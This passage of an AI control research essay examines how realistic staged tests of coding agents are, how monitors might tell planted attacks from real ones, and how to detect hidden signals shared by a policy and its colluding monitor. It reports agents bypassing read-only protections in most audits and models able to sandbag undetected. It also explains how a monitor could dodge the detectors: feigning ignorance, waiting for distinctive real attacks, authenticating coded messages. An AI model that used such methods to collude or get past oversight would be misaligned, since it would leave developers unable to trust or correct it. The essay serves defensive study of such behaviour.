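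A critic from another model family would make such an agreement less likely. In a trial with ten scenarios, replacing GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 as critic also kept the tests closer to their purpose. But Opus 4.8 might overlook things that only GPT-5.5 finds suspicious.

### Continuing from a real session

An auditor that has to invent a user, a project and weeks of earlier work has many chances to make a mistake. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) avoids most of this by starting in the middle of a recording of a real session. A model chooses a natural place to cut the recording. The model under test receives everything up to the cut as its own history, and the auditor continues in the user's style for up to three exchanges, steering towards a chosen situation.

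The tests used 100 recordings from SWE-Chat, a public collection of coding sessions, and covered three models in three situations, for a total of 900 audits. In one situation, the user asked questions but never requested a change. In another, the agent's password failed and a colleague's password was in a nearby file. In the third, the file that the agent had to edit was read-only.

Lim and Neo measured realism on 90 of these audits, built from ten of the sessions. When a judge compared them with a separate set of real recordings, the audits had a win rate of 42%. The ten original sessions had a win rate of 43% with the same judge, so the baseline for the audits is 43% rather than 50%. Audits that staged the same situations from scratch reached only 29%. Across the full set of 900 audits, models wondered five times whether they were being tested and never asserted that they were. A scan of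 the 100 untouched sessions found one such remark.

Part of this success comes from the design of the comparison. The record of each audit includes the genuine beginning of the session, so the judge was often reading mostly real material. Differences between the sessions accounted for 92% of the variation in win rates, and the situations and models accounted for almost none. A harder test would show the judge only what followed the cut, next to what the real user and computer did at that point. The judge was DeepSeek V4 Flash, which also wrote the continuations, and a stronger judge might have noticed more. Kimi K3, one of the models under test, remarked that an identifier invented by the auditor looked like a "fake mocked value".

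The method still produced frequent misbehaviour. Depending on the model, agents got around the read-only protection in 87 to 94 of 100 audits. When the project's instructions explicitly forbade this, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never did it, but Kimi K3 still did it 13 times.

Real sessions bring limits of their own:

- **Privacy.** Recordings can contain confidential code, names and passwords, and the auditor and judge may run on another company's computers. Ahlqvist and colleagues received some Claude Code sessions for internal use only and had to leave them out of their public release. Replacing the names and passwords protects people, but a careless replacement is a new tell.
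- **Safety.** If the developer restores the real project with its real connections, the agent may do real damage. If the auditor makes up the results, as Lim and Neo's did, the agent can find errors in them. A disconnected copy of the project would be more consistent, but any outside service would stop answering.
- **A foreign history.** All the recordings came from Claude models, and none of the models under test was a Claude model. An agent may notice that it didn't write the steps attributed to it. The scan for test awareness did not look for this.
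- **Stakes.** A genuine beginning makes the surroundings convincing, but an extraordinary opportunity after the cut will still look extraordinary. Lim and Neo's three situations were all fairly ordinary.

Public recordings solve much of the privacy problem, but a later model may have trained on them and recognise the beginning of a recording. A company with its own users can use fresh sessions that outsiders can't get. OpenAI, for example, ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

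### From text logs to screens

All of these measurements used text records. Many agents also work through screenshots, clicking and typing as a person would, and staging a session for them requires keeping many more details consistent.

| What the agent can check | What has to agree |
|---|---|
| Page layout | Logos, menus and links with those of the real site, on every page the agent might open |
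| Clocks | The clock on the screen with the times of emails, log entries and file changes |
| File histories | Dates, earlier versions and leftover downloads with a computer that someone has used for months |
| Other people's replies | Each colleague's style, knowledge and speed of answering with their earlier messages |
| Tool results | The contents of a folder with everything the agent has done to it |

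A virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software, solves the problem in the last row because it actually runs the commands. *SEAM* (2026), a test of 11 models, runs on virtual machines with a working email program and a website that has its own address. However, the site is hosted on the same machine, and an agent might discover this if it looked up where the address leads.

Realistic file histories are harder to stage. *LegacyWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate old office software, starts every run on a fresh Windows machine made from the same image and discards all changes afterwards. This makes the runs comparable, but the machine's files show no history of earlier use unless the developer has built months of ordinary use into the image.

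Longer sessions have more chances for error, as was the case with generated robot video. If each turn has a 1% chance of contradicting something earlier, 26% of sessions contain a contradiction after 30 turns and 87% after 200. Ahlqvist and colleagues found weak evidence of this when they used extra computation to generate more turns instead of better ones. The resulting records were three to five times longer, but even the most realistic ones reached a win rate of only 18% with Sonnet 4.6, compared with 28% for critique refinement on the same scenarios.

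Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how often screenshot-based agents recognise a test. The realism win rate would be fairly easy to adapt by having a judge compare screen recordings, but it might exaggerate what an agent notices while working. In *SEAM*, most agents saw only the current screenshot, the previous two and a text history, so they could miss a clock that had jumped backwards an hour earlier, which a judge with the whole recording could catch.

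### What a monitor would notice

A monitor could also recognize a staged situation. Every study above tested the model that acts, and a situation that fools that model may not fool a monitor that has time to study the finished record. Before using such a record as a planted attack, a developer can improve it, for example by cutting it off soon after the bad action, before the auditor makes a mistake. Continuation audits could supply many such records, since the read-only situation alone produced more than 260 in which a real model broke a real restriction.

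The realism win rate is close to what a developer needs, because the judge reads finished records as a monitor does. But most studies compare tests with ordinary sessions, whereas a colluding monitor has to tell planted attacks from real ones. The tests should therefore be compared with sessions of real misbehaviour. Lim and Neo partly did this by including ten sessions with genuine misbehaviour among their 30 real recordings, so that bad behaviour alone would not mark a record as a test.

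Planted attacks would not have to reach 50%. Suppose that the monitor gives every record a realism score, and that the scores of real and planted attacks form two bell curves of equal width. If *z* is the number of standard deviations below the middle of a bell curve at which the share of cases equals the win rate, a real attack gives the monitor on average

*z*²/ln 2 bits

of evidence that it is real.

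| Win rate of planted attacks | Average evidence from a real attack |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7.8 bits |
| 2% | 6.1 bits |
| 7% | 3.1 bits |
| 10% | 2.4 bits |
| 26% | 0.6 bits |

With 99 planted attacks for every real one, the limit is 6.6 bits of evidence. For planted attacks, an increase from 2% to 7%, which critique refinement achieved with Opus 4.8, would halve the evidence, even though 7% is far below the target of 50%. At 7%, about one real attack in eight would still look genuine enough to give the monitor better than even odds that it was real, but at 26% almost none would.

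The bell curves are an assumption, and a single feature can make it false. Suppose one real attack in ten had some detail that no planted attack ever has, and the monitor could only guess about the rest. The win rate would still be a respectable 45%, but the monitor would be certain that those attacks were real and could wait for one before colluding. A developer should therefore look separately at the records about which the monitor is most confident.

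The monitor may also hide its ability to tell staged records from real ones. A colluding monitor has a reason to fail when asked to identify the staged records, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when instructed to. Training a copy of the monitor on records known to be staged or real would make this ability harder to hide, as would checking whether the monitor's internal activity differs between the two.

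## Comparing a partner's reading with an outsider's

A developer who can neither remove nor read a hidden signal may still be able to detect it from what a partner can do with it.

### The limit on inspecting messages

How well a detector can do from the messages alone depends on how much marked messages differ from ordinary ones. The usual measure is *relative entropy*, written ε. It is the average evidence that one marked message gives a detector that knows exactly how often each message occurs with and without marking. Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, derives the limit

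AUC ≤ 1/2 + √(ε/2),

with ε in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If ε = 0.02, the square root is 0.1, so even the best detector would rank a marked message above an ordinary one at most 60% of the time (an AUC of 0.6). Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, states the same limit for a detector that may raise false alarms on a share α of ordinary traffic. It can catch at most α + √(ε/2) of the marked traffic, which for 1% false alarms and ε = 0.02 is 11%.

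The limit applies only to a detector without the key. An ε of 0.02 nats is about 0.03 bits, but a partner with the key might read all 6.6 bits it needs from the same message. Perfectly secure codes have an ε of 0, and language models have made them practical.

With weaker codes, the evidence adds up across messages. After 25 independent messages at 0.02 nats each, ε is 0.5 and the upper limit on the AUC reaches 1, so the limit no longer rules anything out. But a policy that marks only its real attacks may never send 25 marked messages. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues more generally that a channel with negligible capacity can still do great harm if the partners use it for the one fact that matters.

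Real detectors perform very unevenly across types of marks. The one in *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026) had an AUC of 0.73 for marks made through the choice of synonyms, and at a cautious setting it acted on only one of 104 such texts. For marks made with Unicode characters, it had an AUC of 1.00 and acted on all 104.

### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues propose measuring what a message is worth to each reader. The developer sets a question with a known answer and records how often the suspected partner gets it right with the message and without it. The difference is the partner's gain. An outsider, which is equally able but doesn't know the code, answers the same question. Then

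steganographic gap = partner's gain − outsider's gain.

The normalised gap is the partner's gain minus the outsider's, divided by the partner's gain. It is 0 if the outsider gains as much as the partner and 1 if the outsider gains nothing.

They tested this on a coin-flip task. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, reads a series of flips and writes out its reasoning about whether the coin ends up heads or tails. They trained one version to reason in plain words, one to use a codeword for each side of the coin, and one to use two codewords for each side. A version then had to answer immediately from reasoning written by itself or another version.

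| Partner, which wrote the reasoning | Outsider | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain words | Plain words | 0.01 |
| Two codewords per side | One codeword per side | 0.29 |
| One codeword per side | Plain words | 0.70 |
| Two codewords per side | Plain words | 0.92 |

When partner and outsider were the same version, the gap was always close to zero. The outsider was missing two codewords in both middle rows, yet one gap was more than twice the other. An outsider that already knew part of the code could apparently guess much of the rest. A developer therefore has to measure how much an outsider understands rather than infer it from the size of the code.

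Giving the outsider more time to reason also shrank the gap. Checking its reasoning confirmed that this was because it more often worked out what the codewords meant. Measuring the gap with an outsider that has too little time to reason therefore overstates it.

Anwar and colleagues also trained a paraphraser to minimise the gap without changing the partner's answers. It cut the normalised gap from 0.93 to 0.06. The outsider's gain rose from about 4 to 48 percentage points, while the partner's stayed at 51. A paraphraser trained without the gap as a target left it at 0.91. This is an unusual use of re-encoding because the successful paraphraser kept the signal and made it readable to others, so both the partner and a trusted model can read it.

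For a policy and its monitor, the developer can test whether the monitor is better than an outsider at telling real attacks from planted ones. Suppose both readers see equal numbers of each, and the real attacks carry a 6.6-bit pattern. The outsider guesses and is right half the time. A monitor with the key recognises every real attack and mistakes only about 1% of the planted ones for real, so it is right 99.5% of the time. A signal strong enough to offset a ratio of 99 planted attacks to each real one would produce a gap of almost 50 percentage points, which a few dozen items would reveal.

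This assumes that the monitor shows what it knows and that the developer has some real, marked attacks to use, perhaps from staged situations.

### Choosing the outsider

An outsider that is less able than the partner produces a gap even when there is no hidden signal. Anwar and colleagues prove this with a noisy measurement of a yes-or-no fact. A reader that sets a sensible cut-off is right 69% of the time, and one that always gives the same answer is right 50% of the time, a gap of 19 points.

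The results were similar for the six marks in the loan summaries. The partner beat the outsider by 27 to 52 points on every mark, including the slanted facts that no rewriting had removed. But the outsider had learned the task on short bulleted summaries, and it got only 48% right on the summaries with marked headings, which were long and analytical. When it first restated each summary in its own style, it got 65% right, so about a third of the partner's lead on marked headings had come from the unfamiliar style.

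An outsider can also be too closely related to the partner. In another test, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher and asked several models to recover a secret from it. With 5,000 training examples, the gap between partner and outsider was 56 points when the outsider was GPT-5, but only 9 points when it was an ordinary GPT-4.1. The related model could apparently read much of the cipher, though GPT-5's stricter guardrails may also have lowered its score.

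An outsider copied from the partner's base model may share a convention with the partner and hide the gap, while one from another model family may create a gap just because it is different. Anwar and colleagues recommend using several outsiders of varying ability. A gap that persists with all the capable ones is better evidence than any single comparison.

Signals that anyone can read produce no gap between partner and outsider. In one version of the loan task, a model learned to convey the right decision through the tone of its summaries, and both then reached 88%. A monitor might recognise its policy by an equally obvious style. The developer can deal with that case more easily, because a trusted model can also recognise the style and copy it into planted attacks.

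### Rewording a message to see who reacts

The gap measures what a partner can extract from a message when asked. Denamganaï instead tests whether the partner acts on the message's exact wording while doing its normal job.

The test took place in a simulated market with three sellers and three buyers, all played by the model DeepSeek v4-flash. In each of ten rounds, sellers could send a message that the other sellers read before setting their next price. In some markets, a code in one seller's wording signaled to its partner whether to hold or lower its price. Denamganaï wrote this seller's messages in advance, so they had the same mix of meanings with and without the code.

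The comparison used logged prompts and had four steps:

1. Take the prompt that the partner received in some round, and have another model reword the seller's message without changing its meaning.
2. Give the partner's model the original prompt and the reworded one, five times each, and compare how often it lowers, holds, raises or withdraws its price.
3. Do the same with an outsider, a fresh copy of the model in the partner's seat, without the partner's private instructions and notes.
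4. Subtract the outsider's change from the partner's.

The change is the share of replies that would have to switch category for the two sets to match, minus the variation between two sets of replies to the same prompt. Denamganaï also used a language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, to classify each market as collusive or not, based on all the sellers' messages in it.

| Market | Partner's change minus outsider's (95% interval) | Markets flagged from messages |
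|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 9 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, no code | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, intention stated openly | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus and code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 6 of 10 |
| Code, with a stated intention that agrees | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) | 9 of 10 |
| Code, with a stated intention that disagrees | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) | (same ten markets) |

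The rewording test separated the markets with a code from those without one. The message reader flagged nearly all the honest markets because their sellers talked openly about minimum prices. It flagged fewer of the markets that had only the code. When it read only the one seller's messages, it flagged none of the 50 markets.

The results are averages over 40 rounds in each kind of market, so they don't show how often the test would catch a single colluding pair or accuse an honest one. The code was also easy to detect, because rewording always or nearly always destroyed it and the partner had explicit instructions to follow it. As Denamganaï points out, the test would miss a code carried by the choice of meaning, and it might miss a convention stored in weights that the partner and outsider share.

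A developer could use the same procedure on a monitor by comparing verdicts instead of prices. An honest monitor should judge a program the same way after someone rewords the policy's comments. If it approves the original and objects to the reworded copy, the developer should find out why.

### Tool calls and timing

A policy could also send a signal through the order of its commands or the pauses between them. The detector that Ghanem proposed in August 2026 combines five kinds of evidence:

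- how closely an agent's output predicts the outcome over many runs
- whether that link disappears when the agents' identities are shuffled
- whether the wording departs from what is usual in that context
- whether the intervals between actions are unusually regular or varied
- whether the sequence of tool calls and their inputs is unusual

The shuffling test can be worked by hand. Suppose a monitor approves 50 of 100 doubtful actions, and 50 of the 100 arrived in even-numbered seconds. If approval is unrelated to timing, about 50 actions will either arrive in an even second and be approved or arrive in an odd second and be rejected, with a standard deviation of 5. A count of 80 would be six standard deviations above that, and the developer would have found a link between timing and approval without knowing the code.

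To limit false alarms, Ghanem runs the detector on sessions known to be free of collusion and sets the threshold so that only 1% or 0.1% of them exceed it. The 0.1% threshold requires at least 1,000 such sessions, and a developer with 100,000 sessions a day would still get about 100 false alarms a day. The detection rate is unknown, because the paper's detection figures are all placeholders for experiments Ghanem has yet to run.

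Timing and other metadata are probably not enough by themselves to detect collusion. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) found that they were not enough to detect attacks in general, and its detector also reads what the agent sends to each tool and what the tool returns.

All such statistics require repeated observations. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) describes a detector that improves as it observes the same agents for more rounds. When it observed each agent only once, its score for what a pair of agents share had an AUC of 0.52, close to chance. If a monitor let through only a single important attack, the detector would have no pattern to find.

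Honest agents can produce the same patterns. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) therefore tests detectors on groups that only look like colluders, such as agents that coordinate honestly in private or refuse an instruction to collude. For a policy and its monitor, the most important innocent explanation is a shared blind spot. The monitor's approvals would then correlate closely with the policy's faults, and the shuffling test would raise an alarm. The rewording test would not raise one if the monitor overlooked the fault in both versions.

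### Images, robot video and internal states

Anwar and colleagues name three conditions for comparing a partner with an outsider. The developer must be able to intercept the item and replay it to both. The partner and the outsider must both be able to respond without doing harm. The signal must affect the response soon enough for the test to detect it.

Images meet these conditions well. A file can be copied exactly, and a verdict on it is only text and comes at once. The difficulty is finding an outsider that reads images as well as the monitor does. If the monitor can read a small account number in a screenshot and the outsider can't, the monitor gains more from the picture even if it isn't colluding. The rewording test also becomes harder, because rebuilding a picture may blur the number. An honest monitor would then change its verdict, and subtracting the outsider's change corrects for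 this only if the outsider had relied on the same number.

A finished robot video is just as easy to replay, but a live feed is harder because a monitor that can stop the robot or ask for another camera view changes what happens next. The developer would need a simulator to show both readers the consequences of their choices, and the simulator could reveal the test. The clips must also be long enough, because the simulated robots' keyed movements needed at least five seconds to convey a goal. A two-second clip might show no gap between the two readers even if the robot was signalling the whole time.

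Internal states can be copied exactly too, but an outsider with a different architecture may be unable to read them. It then gains nothing, and the normalised gap is 1 even for an innocent message. Translating the states might help, but *Latent-in-the-Middle* (2026) notes that earlier security research on caches assumed that the same model writes and reads a cache. If a translator drops part of the content, the developer can't tell whether the outsider missed a hidden signal or received a bad translation. An outsider with the same weights needs no translator, but it may share the partner's conventions.

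*Beyond the Transcript* (2026) proposes a comparison that needs no outsider. It runs the same interaction three times, once with the sender's internal state delivered, once with a neutral state in its place, and once with nothing delivered. If the receiver behaves harmfully only in the first run, the sender's state probably caused the behaviour. Cheng and colleagues used similar logic when they swapped caches between problems.

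The neutral state for a monitor has to be chosen carefully, because an honest monitor also judges differently when it loses the policy's account of its work. A state computed from a reworded version of the same text would be a better substitute.

### A monitor that behaves differently when replayed

All these comparisons assume that the monitor doesn't adapt to them. A colluding monitor that suspects it is being tested could pretend to understand no more than the outsider does, and the gap would disappear. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge this and add that models' growing ability to recognise tests makes the problem worse.

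They reply that such pretence is difficult to get right. A monitor that ignored the message would stand out, so a pretending monitor has to match the outsider's level of understanding. If the developer keeps the outsider's identity secret, or uses several outsiders, the monitor lacks the information it needs to match that level. The developer can also look for inconsistent answers from different copies of the monitor, or train a copy to do its best on the test question. These measures make pretence harder, but nobody has tried them on a monitor that was pretending.

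A monitor can pretend most easily when the developer asks it a direct question, such as which attacks are real, because it never gets that question in its normal work. The rewording test involves no new question. A monitor without memory that receives exactly the same prompt as before cannot tell that it is a replay. In Denamganaï's earlier markets, the most frequent reply to a replayed prompt matched the logged action in 84% of rounds, and in the later markets it matched in 92%.

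The reworded copy differs from the original, and Denamganaï warns that colluders who expect rewording could defeat the test by authenticating their genuine messages. But suppose the monitor passes a real attack because it has the right pattern, and the developer later shows it a reworded copy without the pattern. If the monitor treats the copy as a planted attack and reports it, it exposes the original. If it passes the copy to stay consistent, it has to pass other reworded attacks too, and the developer can plant some of those. This works only if the rewording removes the pattern and leaves the attack recognisable.

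Replaying is less reliable when a monitor works in several steps, for example by running a program's tests or looking something up. Zhu, Zuo and Sun (2026) point out in *Blindfold* that a replay of a whole sequence of actions is a different episode, so a faithful comparison has to run alongside the original. They note that even a silent check run this way can be detected by the delay it adds.

A replay must also include everything that could affect how the monitor uses a signal. Anwar and colleagues prove that a message can show no gap in one context but a clear gap when one more fact is added, because the partner can't interpret the message without that fact. The fact could be a date, a file on the computer or the monitor's belief that it is no longer being tested. They also prove that for any fixed list of test questions, some hidden message shows no gap on any of them. For a monitor, missing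 context is a greater danger than missing questions, because the developer already knows which question matters but may not know which fact the monitor needs to use the signal.
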